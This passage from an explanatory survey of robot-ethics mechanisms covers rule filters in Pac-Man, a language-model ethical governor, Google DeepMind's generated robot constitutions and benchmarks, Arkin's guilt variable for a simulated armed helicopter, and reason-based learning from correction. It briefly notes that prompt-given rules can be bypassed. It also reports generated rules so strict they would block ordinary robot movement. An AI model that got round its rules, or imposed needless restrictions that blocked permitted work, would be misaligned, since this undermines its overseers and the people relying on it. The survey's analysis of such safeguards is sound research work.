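Neufeld and colleagues then tried to prevent these traps by forbidding Pac-Man to enter the cells that held power pellets. Pac-Man does not need power pellets to win, yet it won only 13.9 per cent of its games. It had learned its policy without this rule, so the policy kept recommending the blocked direction. When the next best move was to stop, Pac-Man stood still, sometimes until a ghost caught it. When the researchers forbade the whole area around each power pellet, which also contained food, Pac-Man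 lost all 1,000 games. A care robot could fail in the same way if its policy still directed it to the bathroom where the resident keeps her tablets after somebody had barred it from that room.

A filter can also fail because the learner still earns rewards for breaches. In another version, Pac-Man was allowed to eat any ghost once it had broken the rule. It ate 97 ghosts in 1,000 games, compared with about 43 under the plain rule. Part of the increase came from more first breaches, which the new permission did not cover. Neufeld and colleagues think the extra points affected what Pac-Man learned, leading it into more situations where it could not avoid eating a ghost. They suggest withholding the reward for any breach.

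### Training the rules in

Their later work does something close to this, but with penalties. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, subtract a penalty from the reward each time the learner breaks a rule:

new reward = game reward − the penalty for each rule broken

The experiments used deep neural networks, a smaller maze and an automatic search for penalties of the right size. Training with the penalty reduced the number of ghosts the networks ate per game from about 3.7 to fewer than 0.01.

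Conflicting rules were harder. One pair of rules forbade eating ghosts but required Pac-Man to eat one before its score reached 100. The better of two learning algorithms ate about one ghost per game, the minimum required, and missed the deadline in under 4 per cent of games, compared with about 40 per cent for the other algorithm. When the networks had to learn from pictures of the screen, training on conflicting rules did not produce a policy good enough to report.

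The 2026 study also gives a reason not to rank rules too strictly. If avoiding collisions always came first, a self-driving car would never leave the garage, because every journey carries some risk. Neufeld and colleagues therefore accept slightly more breaches of an important rule when this prevents many breaches of a less important one. Their method needs a numerical weight for how much more the important rule counts, which rankings were meant to avoid.

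Penalties and filters suit different rules. A network trained with penalties can plan around a rule, which the supervised Pac-Man could not do, but according to the group's article on the research site AIhub, it needs retraining whenever the rules change. A supervisor can apply a new rule on the next turn, and its log records which rule blocked which action. Training seems better for a rule that will never change, and a designer can still keep a filter behind the trained network.

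Both methods received exact facts about the maze from the game. A robot would have to get these facts from its sensors, so both methods share the weakness of Arkin's governor.

### A risk score for a robot arm

A supervisor needs someone to translate each situation into logical symbols, which is difficult for a robot arm that takes orders such as "pass the scissors to the boy". *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut, 2026) uses a classifier to judge the wording directly. The classifier is DistilBERT, a small language model, trained further on part of the ETHICS dataset, a collection of short descriptions of morally acceptable and unacceptable actions.

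The classifier reads a description of a task and produces two probabilities, one that the task is unsafe and one that it is acceptable. The governor combines them into a risk score:

R = 0.6 × p + 0.2 × U + 0.2 × V

Here p is the probability that the task is unsafe, U is the classifier's uncertainty (1 minus the larger of the two probabilities), and V is the variance of the two probabilities. If R is below a threshold τ, the arm carries out the task; otherwise, it moves to a preset safe pose. The paper gives no value for τ.

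The formula looks as if it makes the arm more careful when the classifier is unsure, but its last two terms pull in opposite directions. With two classes, the variance is (p − 0.5)², which is zero when the classifier is evenly split and highest when it is certain:

| p | 0.6 × p | 0.2 × U | 0.2 × V | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.59 |
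| 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.65 |

As the classifier goes from evenly split to certain, the uncertainty term falls by 0.10 and the variance term offsets half of that drop. The two terms also do not change what the arm does. R increases whenever p increases, so any threshold on R stops the same tasks as some threshold on p alone. The two terms could matter if the classifier had three or more classes.

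How well the governor works therefore depends on the classifier, which sorted 2,782 descriptions as follows:

| Correct label | Classified as acceptable | Classified as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 1,173 | 324 |
| Unsafe | 419 | 866 |

The classifier was right about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for calling everything acceptable. It missed 419 of the unsafe cases, about a third, and raised 324 false alarms. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut describe the governor as a conservative safety filter, but such a filter should produce more false alarms than misses. A lower threshold would catch more unsafe tasks but also stop more harmless ones.

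The training curves suggest that the classifier partly memorised its examples. Its loss, a measure of error that is higher when the classifier is confident but wrong, fell from about 0.62 to below 0.05 on the training descriptions but rose from about 0.55 to nearly 1.75 on descriptions held back for validation. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut acknowledge the overfitting and call for better ways to prevent it. Overfitting is a particular problem in this design because it uses the classifier's confidence as a measure of risk.

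The researchers also tested the governor only on written descriptions of robot tasks. Unless the text mentioned them, the boy's age and whether he was running towards the arm would not affect the score for the scissors order. The researchers intend the governor to judge the purpose of a task and leave physical hazards to other safety systems, and they plan to add cameras and proximity sensors. Despite the name "neuro-symbolic", the symbolic part of the published algorithm is a single comparison with τ.

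### Constitutions made from pictures

A larger model can apply rules it has never trained on if someone writes them out. A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language given to the language model that directs a robot. Roboticists asked in 2009 why they didn't build Asimov's laws into robots answered that the laws "are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Today a developer can paste the laws into the model's prompt, before the request.

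The harder problem is deciding what the rules should be. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, wanted rules for the countless small dangers of ordinary places, such as leaving a soft toy on a hot stove or serving peanuts to someone with an allergy. They work at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and their ASIMOV benchmark is a large set of test questions about such dangers. Staging the dangers with real robots would be unsafe, so they generated them:

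1. They took an ordinary frame from videos of robots and people doing everyday tasks.
2. A vision-language model, which handles both pictures and text, suggested a dangerous change, such as adding a chainsaw to the table.
3. An image generator made the change.
4. The vision-language model wrote several contexts for the new picture, with good, bad and neutral instructions for each, and rules that would prevent the bad ones.

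The same instruction can be right in one context and wrong in another. A demolition robot may pick up the chainsaw to cut a table leg, but a robot butler clearing the dinner table should not. One rule from this picture was "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". The benchmark also includes dilemmas, some from science fiction, and text questions that a model wrote from hospital injury reports.

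The process produced far too many rules for one constitution. The most successful way of combining them, auto-merge, goes through the rules one at a time and adds a rule only if the constitution doesn't already cover it and it causes no ethical conflict with the others. The resulting rules range from broad advice about putting people's safety first to "I should avoid touching door handles without adult supervision", which would prevent most robots from moving between rooms. Sermanet and colleagues say that a hospital might want such a rule, and that people should review and edit every constitution before a robot uses it.

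The vision-language model takes the constitution, the picture, the context and an instruction as input, and outputs whether the instruction violates the constitution. It can also give a reason, cite the rule and suggest a correction. In one example, a robot chef receives an instruction to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The model finds a violation, cites a rule about fire and electricity, and suggests turning the stove off first.

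Sermanet and colleagues tried the check live in a video call. The model allowed a knife to cut a banana but rejected the cut when a hand lay on the chopping board instead. In another session, it rejected cutting the banana because a rule protected fragile items. It also protected an egg as a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues do not count this as a mistake, since some people would agree.

### Automatic amendment

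Such misfires are common with short, absolute rules, and Sermanet and colleagues use a language model to look for them. The model invents a situation in which following the rule would be wrong, then writes an amendment to cover it. It repeats these steps until it finds no more such situations or reaches a set number of rounds. For example, Asimov's First Law would stop a robot surgeon from making the first cut, so the amendment lets the robot act if this minimises harm. Hutler and colleagues wanted roughly the same exemption for proper incisions, but the amendment's wording is much looser. It would also seem to let the surgeon sacrifice one patient to save five, which Hutler and colleagues' principle forbids.

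The table gives the percentage of answers that matched human labels for several constitutions. In the normal test, the model simply answered the question. In the reversed test, its instructions were to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still follow its constitution strictly. The reversed test measures how much of the guidance comes from the rules rather than from the model's training.

| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal | Reversed | Average |
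|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's three laws, 10 rounds of amendment | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 32 generated rules | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| 32 generated rules, 5 rounds of amendment | 33,776 | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 128 generated rules, 10 rounds of amendment | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

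Amendment raised the average for the 32 generated rules from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent, and the best constitution reached 84.3 per cent. Both of these headline results depend heavily on the reversed test. In the normal test, the best constitution in the table beat having no constitution by only about four percentage points, and the 32 rules did worse than no constitution until the model amended them. The model without a constitution was also asked a vaguer question, whether the instruction was undesirable. "Do no harm" alone scored 86.3 per cent in the normal test.

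Amendment made Asimov's laws worse in both tests, so a developer can't assume that more rounds will help. It also makes constitutions very long. Sermanet and colleagues recommend written rules partly because people can read and correct them, but few people will read 298,000 characters, about the length of a short novel. A 12,545-character constitution of 32 amended rules based on science fiction did nearly as well, averaging 82.3 per cent. Long lists also tend to contain rules that overlap or conflict, and most of the generated lists lack the explicit order of priority that a reason theory has.

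### Agreement is not safety

A score of 84.3 per cent means that the model's answers agreed with human labels that often. The benchmark consists of questions, and no robot acted on the answers, so the score doesn't measure how many injuries a robot would prevent. People labelled only 1,140 of the collection's nearly three million instructions. Missing a poisoning lowers the score as much as misjudging a broken plate, so two models with equal scores could differ greatly in the harm they would allow.

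The study used Gemini 1.5 Pro for these comparisons, and Google's robots now run on much newer models. A better model would probably need a constitution less in the normal test. Sermanet and colleagues argue that shared rules would still be worthwhile because they give different models a common standard and let people see which rule a decision relied on. Small models that must respond quickly may also lack the knowledge to work without them.

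People can sometimes bypass rules that a model receives in its prompt. Sermanet and colleagues therefore proposed, but did not build, a "safety brain", a separate and guarded module that would check every instruction the main model sends to the robot's body. It would sit in roughly the same place as Arkin's governor, but would use a constitution instead of a constraint database.

### The newest tests and robot models

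Google DeepMind released ASIMOV-2.0, a harder version of its ASIMOV safety benchmark, in autumn 2025. It covers real injuries more fully and adds generated videos and questions about physical limits, according to *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025). *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in use, summarises three gaps that the benchmark revealed. Models understood danger better in text than in video. None reasoned adequately about the limits of a particular robot body, such as how much force its gripper may use. Small models that can run on the robot scored lower than large ones in a data centre, which matters for a robot that has to react before a distant server can reply. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), the paper that introduced ASIMOV-2.0, says that closing these gaps would help AI systems meet industrial standards, which grade how reliable a safety function has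 to be.

The laboratory's newest robot models came out on 30 July 2026. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes a reasoning model that talks to people and plans the steps of a task, and a motor model that turns each step into movement. The division resembles the planning and reactive layers of older robots, except that both layers are now trained networks. A new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests whether the reasoning model can supervise the motor model safely. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals* page, it covers four abilities:

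- refusing tasks that break operating limits
- triggering a protective stop when hardware fails or a person comes too close
- keeping the motor model away from tasks that it probably can't do
- asking a person for help when an instruction or a scene is unclear

This comes closer to measuring prevention than the 2025 questions did, because the model has to intervene, not just give a verdict. A filter cannot ask for help, and asking for help would suit the care robot whose resident refuses her tablet. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the new reasoning model stopped a humanoid robot when a person was nearby and restarted it only once the area was clear. The model also outperformed its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby.

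Arkin's governor checked the final response, but a reasoning model that approves "put the pan on the shelf" checks only the instruction, not the path the arm will take. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* recommends safeguards at both levels, with a reasoning model to judge what a task means and separate hardware-specific controllers to prevent collisions and limit force. *ARC* adds that passing ASIMOV-Agentic shows how a model behaves under test conditions. Passing doesn't certify the whole robot or determine what that robot may do at a particular site.

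Google DeepMind is also cautious about its own models. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes stopping for people as a research feature and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". In the model card for its new reasoning model, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the company tells users not to rely on the robotics models for safety-critical work, such as in healthcare and transport. Bringing an elderly woman her heart tablets would probably count as safety-critical.

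## Restricting a robot after it causes harm: the guilt variable

Most of the modules described so far don't change after a disaster. If a strike by Arkin's simulated aircraft killed more people than the damage estimator had predicted, the ethical governor would check the next strike with the same estimator and have the same weapons to choose from. Arkin and Patrick Ulam designed a module for this situation, the ethical adaptor, and presented it in *An ethical adaptor* (2009). The module keeps a number called the guilt variable, which rises when the robot causes unexpected harm. As the guilt variable rises, the module switches off the robot's weapons, starting with the most destructive.

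Arkin and colleagues took guilt from a list of moral emotions by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. Guilt concerns a particular act, whereas shame concerns the whole person. Guilt therefore fits the design's aim, stated in Arkin's *Moral Emotions for Robots*, of making the event that raised the guilt variable less likely to happen again. The word "guilt" refers only to this number and does not imply that the robot feels anything.

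### What makes the number rise

After every use of a weapon, the robot estimates the damage from its own sensors, reports by commanders on the ground and any other intelligence. It considers civilian casualties, casualties on its own side and damage to civilian buildings. The adaptor then compares these figures with what the governor's damage estimator predicted before the strike. If d is the observed damage of one type, d̂ the predicted damage and t a tolerance, the guilt variable rises when:

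d − d̂ > t

If the designer sets the tolerance for civilian casualties at zero, a single unexpected casualty raises the guilt variable. Criticism from an operator or other friendly personnel also raises it.

The comparison measures how far the actual harm differs from the prediction, not the harm itself. Suppose the estimator predicts four civilian deaths, the governor accepts them because the target is important, and four civilians die. The difference is zero, so the guilt variable doesn't change unless somebody complains. This is partly reasonable, because the governor has already taken the expected deaths into account, and the adaptor deals with cases in which the governor had the wrong figures. But an estimator that always predicted high damage would keep the guilt variable low without stopping attacks on targets with the highest rating, because the governor accepts even high damage for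 those targets.

### A formula from the psychology of guilt

To decide how far the number should rise, Arkin and Ulam adapted a model that the psychologists Dirk Smits and Paul De Boeck published in 2003. The original gives the probability P that person i feels guilty in situation j:

ln(Pᵢⱼ / (1 − Pᵢⱼ)) = aⱼ(βⱼ − θᵢ)

Here βⱼ is the situation's power to make people feel guilty, θᵢ is the person's threshold and aⱼ is a weight for the situation. When βⱼ equals θᵢ, the probability is 50 per cent. The situation's power is itself a weighted sum of components, plus a constant τ:

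βⱼ = σ₁βⱼ₁ + σ₂βⱼ₂ + … + τ

Smits and De Boeck tested the model on high-school students, who imagined themselves in ten situations, such as copying someone's homework. The model's components were a sense of having broken a norm, worry about the act and a wish to make amends. The students' answers determined the weight of each component, and worry had the largest weight.

The adaptor drops the logarithm and treats the right-hand side as an amount of guilt:

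guiltᵢⱼ = aⱼ(βⱼ − θᵢ)

It also replaces the students' reactions with four measures of damage:

| Component | Weight σ |
|---|---|
| Casualties on the robot's own side | ∞ |
| Civilian casualties | 1 |
| Civilian casualties beyond what the target's importance allows | 50 |
| Damage to civilian buildings beyond what the target's importance allows | 25 |

The constant τ now represents the operator's criticism, θᵢ is a threshold that people set for the robot before the mission, and aⱼ depends on the mission's importance.

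The adaptor keeps little of the psychological model beyond the form of its equation. In the original model, a lower aⱼ moves the probability of guilt towards 50 per cent, which can mean more guilt or less. In the adaptor, a lower aⱼ reduces how much the harm counts. Arkin and colleagues chose the weights in the table arbitrarily, without using the students' answers, and describe them as placeholders. The psychological model provides no evidence that the robot's number behaves like a person's guilt.

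The weights are placeholders, but they count casualties on the robot's own side far more heavily than civilian casualties within the allowed limit. One casualty on its own side raises the guilt variable to its maximum and disarms the robot. A civilian casualty within the limit adds at most 1, and on a mission of medium importance it would take 134 of them to disarm the robot.

### Two strikes in a simulated mission

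The published test ran in MissionLab, the simulator that Arkin's group had used for the governor. An unmanned helicopter patrols between two kill zones with orders to attack the enemy soldiers it identifies there. It carries guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun. Each weapon is in its own class with its own guilt threshold, and more destructive classes have lower thresholds. The maximum is 100, and the mission is of medium importance, which sets aⱼ at 0.75.

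In the first zone, the helicopter uses its bombs, having predicted no civilian casualties and no excessive damage to buildings. Troops nearby then discover that the strike killed two civilians, and the helicopter detects a badly damaged civilian building. The adaptor calculates:

0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

The 2 stands for the two deaths. The other two terms each reflect an error of one step on a scale of damage, because the estimator predicted no damage and the actual damage was "low". The total passes the threshold for the bombs, so the adaptor disables them and the helicopter carries on.

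In the second zone, it has to use missiles. More civilians die than it predicted, and the guilt variable reaches the maximum. The adaptor now disables everything, including the chain gun, which the helicopter had not used in either attack. The rule is:

if V > V_max, no lethal response is permitted

V, the running total of guilt, cannot fall during a mission, so the ban lasts until people have reviewed what happened, unless an operator overrides it. The helicopter can stay in the field for work such as reconnaissance. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), a final report to the US Army Research Office, describes a survey in which soldiers, policymakers, roboticists and members of the public found reconnaissance the most acceptable military role for robots.

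The example leaves out two parts of the formula, the operator's criticism τ and the threshold θᵢ. A threshold of 10 would have reduced the first increase from 57.75 to 50.25. A threshold above 77 would have made the increase negative, which contradicts the rule that guilt only rises. A complete program would therefore need to treat negative results as zero, and incidents below the threshold would then add no guilt, however often they happened.

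The example also departs from the definition of excess casualties, which is a number of people, by using one step on the scale for two deaths. If both deaths had counted as excess casualties, the first strike would have added 95.25 and nearly disarmed the helicopter by itself.

Arkin and colleagues call the test a proof of concept and warn that none of its values are recommendations for real missions. The test shows that the program adds up the numbers and disables the weapons as intended, but not that the adaptor would save lives. Communications of the ACM's *Ethical Robots* reported that it was unclear when, if ever, the US Defense Department would adopt Arkin's architecture.

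### Less guilt on a more important mission

Changing only the importance of the mission gives these results for the same strike:

| Importance of the mission | aⱼ | Guilt from the first strike | Identical strikes needed to pass 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 77 | 2 |
| Medium | 0.75 | 57.75 | 2 |
| High | 0.5 | 38.5 | 3 |

On a mission of high importance, six civilians would die before the adaptor disarmed the robot, rather than four.

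One reason for the discount is that disarming a robot is a greater loss when its mission is more important. Another is that the laws of war allow attackers to accept more harm to civilians for a more important aim. But this principle of proportionality concerns harm that the attacker expected and weighed against the aim, and nobody weighed the two deaths because the estimator had predicted none. The target's importance had also already counted once, when it determined how much damage the governor would accept.

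A more practical objection is that the guilt variable is useful mainly as evidence that the robot's predictions are unreliable. An estimator that missed two people is no more reliable on an important mission, and its errors there are, if anything, more dangerous, because the governor permits more destructive attacks.

The discount also applies unevenly. A casualty on the robot's own side counts as infinite, which remains infinite when halved, so it disarms the robot on any mission. The operator's criticism is inside the brackets, so it counts half as much on a mission of high importance as on one of low importance.

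A designer who wanted to tolerate more accidents on important missions could leave the guilt score at 77 and double the limits instead. The robot would respond to civilian harm in the same way, but people reviewing two missions would see the same score for the same harm, and the decision to tolerate more of it would be explicit.

### Bad luck and bad judgement

A single number cannot show why something went wrong. In *Blame, What is it Good For?*, Briggs makes this point about robots that judge people, using the example of a delivery robot that gives some of its parcels to a helpful employee called Bob. If a parcel goes missing, Bob may have stolen it, forgotten it, lacked access to the building, or left it with someone who had a similar name. Somebody else may also have taken it after he delivered it correctly. If Bob forgot, the robot should be wary of giving him anything urgent, but if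 he lacked access, it need only avoid sending him to restricted areas. The computational models of blame that Briggs reviewed produce only a degree of blame, which is not enough for the robot to choose between these responses.

The guilt variable has the same limitation. In the helicopter's first strike, any of these causes could have produced a score of 57.75:

| Why the two civilians died | What might prevent a repeat | What disabling the bombs achieves |
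|---|---|---|
| They ran into the area after the bomb was on its way | Watching the area for longer before attacking | Reduces the danger, because the other weapons have a smaller blast |
| The program underestimates the blast of these bombs | A corrected blast model | Removes the danger until someone fixes the program |
| The map showed an occupied house as empty | A corrected map | Little, because the missiles rely on the same map |
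| The robot mistook civilians for soldiers | Better identification | Almost nothing |
| A shell from another unit killed them | Nothing in this robot | Nothing, and the robot loses its bombs |

In the scenario, the missile strike also killed civilians whom the estimator had missed, which suggests that the bombs were only part of the problem. Arkin and colleagues planned a review after each mission that could add new prohibitions based on what was learned, but they had not built it.

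Restricting a robot before anyone knows the cause can still be sensible. If a sound estimator makes a serious error in one strike out of 50, two errors in a row would happen by chance only once in 2,500 pairs of strikes, so two such errors are good evidence of a fault. However, the adaptor doesn't take the number of strikes into account. Two errors in two strikes produce the same total as two errors in 200, and since the total never falls, the adaptor would disarm even a robot with an excellent record if the mission lasted long enough. Dividing the total by the number of strikes would help distinguish chance errors from a faulty estimator, but it would also let a robot with many successful strikes cause more harm before it lost its weapons.

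The adaptor also depends on an accurate count of the damage. If the victims lie under rubble and no friendly troops are nearby, the robot may record no casualties and keep all its weapons. A commander who wants to keep the robot armed has a reason not to search thoroughly for casualties. False reports of harm could disarm a robot whose predictions were accurate. Arkin's group assumed accurate perception for the governor, and the adaptor needs it both before and after a strike.

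A helicopter that reaches its maximum guilt level while protecting a convoy also loses the weapons it would need to defend the convoy in the next ambush. An operator could override the weapons ban, but would have to decide during the fighting whether to trust a machine that had just misjudged two attacks.

The medicine robot would be even harder to restrict this way because its actions have no natural order from most to least destructive. In *Preserving Dignity in Patient Caregiver Relationships Using Moral Emotions and Robots*, Arkin, Scheutz and Tickle-Degnen planned a gentler use of the formula in a robot for people with Parkinson's disease. The number would represent empathy and affect the robot's gestures, words and distance from people. A badly chosen weight might make the robot seem cold or overfamiliar, but it wouldn't cause anyone to lose care.

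### Arkin's reply

Arkin and colleagues accept that the adaptor has many adjustable numbers, as other control systems do, and suggest that designers could set them through simulation or a future learning method. Their main defence is that unexpected results can only make the robot act in a "monotonically less destructive manner". The robot gives up its weapons too early if the weights are too high and too late if they are too low, but even then it is no more heavily armed than a robot without an adaptor. They think a robot able to "throw down one's arms" when events go wrong is better than one that can't.

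Once the robot has lost all its weapons, this is a good answer to critics who worry about the exact weights, but it is less convincing while the robot has lost only some of them. Suppose a guided bomb from the east would destroy a target without harming anyone else, while any missile attack would cause a low level of damage to civilian buildings. If the target is important enough to allow that damage, the governor would choose the bomb when it is available and approve a missile when it is not. Taking away the bomb, the more destructive weapon, would then lead to more damage. Such cases may be rare, but the adaptor doesn't check for them.

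The reply also covers only the harm that the robot causes. If the helicopter was the only thing protecting a village, more people could die because it stopped firing than because of its errors. That is a reason to have a person ready to take over, but perhaps not a reason to leave a faulty robot armed.

### Mechanical conscience

In *Mechanical Conscience*, Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026) keep the idea of a running total but use it differently. They place a filter between a robot's controller and its motors, as Arkin did with the governor, but this filter changes an action slightly instead of allowing or blocking it. They argue that governors and consequence engines judge single actions or short plans, and so can miss small deviations that add up over time or across several machines.

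The designer writes each norm as a function φ, which is zero or positive when the robot complies and negative when it doesn't. The size of a negative value measures how serious the breach is. The total deviation for situation x and action u is:

Ψ(x, u) = Σ αᵢ × max(0, −φᵢ(x, u))

Here αᵢ is the importance of norm i. Good behaviour under one norm cannot make up for a breach of another, because a norm that the robot respects adds zero. The filter then chooses the action u that minimises:

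‖u − u_base‖² + η × Ψ(x, u)

The first term is the squared distance from the controller's proposed action, u_base, so it penalizes large changes. The number η determines how strongly the filter corrects breaches.

Suppose a robot's controller proposes a speed of 2 metres per second where the limit is 1, and the norm has a weight of 1. If η is 1, the filter reduces the speed to 1.5, which still breaks the limit. If η is 2, the robot slows to exactly 1. But with η still at 2, a proposed speed of 4 metres per second is reduced only to 3. Worse proposals need a stronger filter, so no fixed η guarantees compliance if proposals can be arbitrarily bad. This may be acceptable for keeping a polite distance from people. For a rule against attacking hospitals, the governor's veto is safer because it blocks the attack, while the filter might only modify it.

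Batzorig and colleagues prove that Ψ is zero exactly when the robot complies with every norm, and that the filter always has a best action to choose if the norms vary smoothly enough and the range of actions is limited. They also prove that giving norms more weight relative to the task never increases the expected total deviation. This last proof covers a planner that finds the best policy over a whole period, but not the one-step filter, which could make a small correction now and cause a larger breach later, as the 2015 consequence engine could.

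### What the simulations measured

In the first illustration, a simple simulated system drifts out of a circular permitted area without the filter and stays inside with it. The second illustration varies β, the weight given to norms, and the best balance between compliance and task performance occurs when β is between about 0.8 and 2.

The most informative test has four simulated agents crossing a shared space, each heading for its own goal. They are supposed to stay at least 0.15 units apart. Over 200 runs of each version, the averages were:

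| What the filter enforced | Time steps with a near-collision | Tasks completed | Mechanical guilt (no filter = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.7% | 96.4% | 1.00 |
| Each agent's own norms | 17.9% | 95.8% | 0.92 |
| The same, plus distance between pairs | 3.1% | 92.2% | 0.18 |
| The same, plus a norm against group deadlock | 2.4% | 91.5% | 0.13 |

The full version cut near-collisions by about seven-eighths and lowered task completion by roughly 5 percentage points. Most of the improvement came from adding the rule about distance. Unsurprisingly, a filter without that rule did little to keep the agents apart, which illustrates why checking each machine separately can fail. The norms here are about traffic rather than ethics, and somebody would still have to write a φ for something like dignity. Batzorig and colleagues describe the results as illustrative and leave tests on physical robots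 and comparisons with ethical governors to future work.

### A total that changes nothing

The last column of the table reports what Batzorig and colleagues call mechanical guilt, the sum of the deviations over time:

G = Σ γᵗ × Ψₜ

The discount γ is above 0 and no greater than 1. If it is below 1, later breaches count for less. With γ at 0.99, a breach at step 500 adds less than 1 per cent of what it would have added at the start. Discounting makes sense in a plan, because the distant future is uncertain, but it is odd in a record for human overseers, who would probably care most about what the robot did recently.

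The sum also cannot detect harm made up entirely of acceptable steps. If a care robot reminds the woman about her tablet 20 times in a day, and each reminder is polite enough to satisfy every norm, the robot's mechanical guilt is zero. A designer could write a norm that counts reminders, but then that norm, rather than the sum, would detect the pestering.

Batzorig and colleagues want robots to earn a lasting trust that they call "resonant dependability", which they define as expected guilt approaching zero over time. Taken literally, this definition is almost impossible to meet, because guilt (G) is a sum of amounts that are never negative. It can't fall, so any breach keeps it above zero permanently. They probably need to use the average deviation per step instead, which a robot could bring down by behaving well after a bad start. Arkin's guilt variable can't fall either, but that restriction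 is deliberate and ends with a review.

The larger difference is that past harm removes future options in Arkin's design but does not affect the filter in mechanical conscience. That filter uses only the current deviation, so a robot with a terrible record gets the same corrections as one with a clean record. The total is kept for people to read. An engineer could make the filter stricter after each breach by raising η as G grows, but the robot would still have the same norms, including any that caused the harm.

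## Learning new moral rules from correction

The guilt variable can disarm a robot, but it doesn't change the rules that led to the harm. To change a rule, somebody has to tell the robot what it should have done, and the robot needs a way to store that correction so that it also applies to new cases.

One way to do this is with a reason theory, a set of rules of the form "this fact is a reason for that action", with an order that determines which reason wins. The philosopher John Horty developed the idea using default logic, in which a rule holds unless something overrides it. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) adapts reason theories for robots that learn by reinforcement.

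### How reasons become duties

Horty's theory has three parts: the facts of the situation (W), the default rules (D) and the order among them (<). A rule must pass three tests before it binds the robot:

- It is triggered, meaning that its fact holds.
- It is not conflicted, meaning that the reasons the robot has accepted don't rule out its action.
- It is not defeated, meaning that no triggered reason of higher rank calls for something incompatible.

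The second test looks circular, because it depends on which reasons the robot has already accepted. Horty gets round this by testing whole sets of rules. A set S passes if the rules that bind, given S, are exactly the rules in S:

S = Binding(S)

A reasoner who accepts such a set has nothing to add to it or drop from it. If several sets meet this condition, Baum and colleagues' robot picks one at random.

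### The robot at the bridge

In their example, a robot carries a package from a northern shore to a southern one across a narrow bridge. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the robot pulls them out. If the robot walks into someone on the bridge, it pushes them in. Two rules cover this:

δ₁: a person is on the bridge → wait

δ₂: a person is drowning → rescue them

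The robot has only one duty if a person is drowning or somebody is standing on the bridge, but not both. When a person is drowning and somebody else is on the bridge, in the robot's way, its two duties conflict. The robot compares the moves that fit each duty. The duty to wait allows every move except the step south onto the bridge, but the rescue has to begin with that step. No move fits both duties, so the program adds "not both" to the facts.

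If the rules have no order, the set {δ₁} passes Horty's test and so does {δ₂}. Suppose the robot picks δ₁ and waits. A moral judge, meaning a person or program that evaluates its conduct, then objects that it should have rescued the person because they were drowning. The robot makes two changes:

1. If it has no rule linking that fact to that duty, it adds one.
2. It ranks the rule above every rule it has just acted on.

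Here the robot already has δ₂, so only the order changes. The table follows a robot that starts with no reasons at all.

| Stage | Reasons | Order | What it does in the hard case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | None | Carries on with the delivery |
| After a correction about each fact separately | δ₁ and δ₂ | None | Waits or rescues, at random |
| After a correction in the hard case | δ₁ and δ₂ | δ₂ above δ₁ | Rescues |

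Baum and colleagues ask only that the robot have good reasons for its choice. They don't try to settle whether it is right to push one person into the water to reach another. They set out the logic and leave testing to later work.

### Dargasz's simulated robot

Dargasz (2025) built and tested the robot in a simulated world of seven by seven squares for a master's thesis at Saarland University, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. The thesis replaced "wait" with a duty not to push anyone off the bridge. Three neural networks turned goals and duties into moves. One delivered packages, one rescued people, and the third predicted which moves would push somebody. A duty not to do something worked as a shield, blocking moves that would violate it. When the robot had a duty to achieve something, control passed to the network trained for it.

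The moral judge was a program with its own reason theory. After 100 runs of feedback, the robot had learned both reasons and put rescue first, as the judge did. In 1,000 test runs, it delivered every package and completed a rescue in all 631 runs in which someone fell in. It also pushed people off the bridge 44 times, and its duties conflicted in 44 runs. Dargasz concludes that it pushed people only when a rescue required it.

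This shows that the update works when the feedback is consistent and the facts are given, but not yet that learning was worth the effort, because the robot learned two rules and one ranking that a programmer had already written into the judge.

The judge and the robot also understood the duties differently. The judge expected the robot to keep off an occupied bridge, but the guarding network had learned only to prevent actual pushes, so the robot walked on while people were crossing. The judge wanted it to save whoever had fallen in first, but it went to the nearest person. The judge objected each time, but the robot disregarded the objections because it already had the reasons in question. Feedback of this kind can add or reorder reasons, but it can't correct a network that has learned the wrong way to act on one.

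### The person on the other bridge

Dargasz then tried a map with two bridges and a person standing permanently on the left one. A delivery network trained without the shield chose the left bridge because it was shorter. Once the shield was on, the robot kept trying to enter the blocked bridge and delivered nothing in 1,000 runs. When Dargasz trained the network with the shield already active, it learned to use the right bridge. For the next test, Dargasz moved the person to the right bridge. Each row gives the results of 1,000 runs.

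| Version of the robot | Packages delivered | People pushed |
|---|---|---|
| Person on the left bridge, as in training | 1,000 | 0 |
| Person on the right bridge, nothing retrained | 1,000 | 438 |
| Guarding network retrained | 586 | 0 |
| Delivery network retrained as well | 1,000 | 0 |

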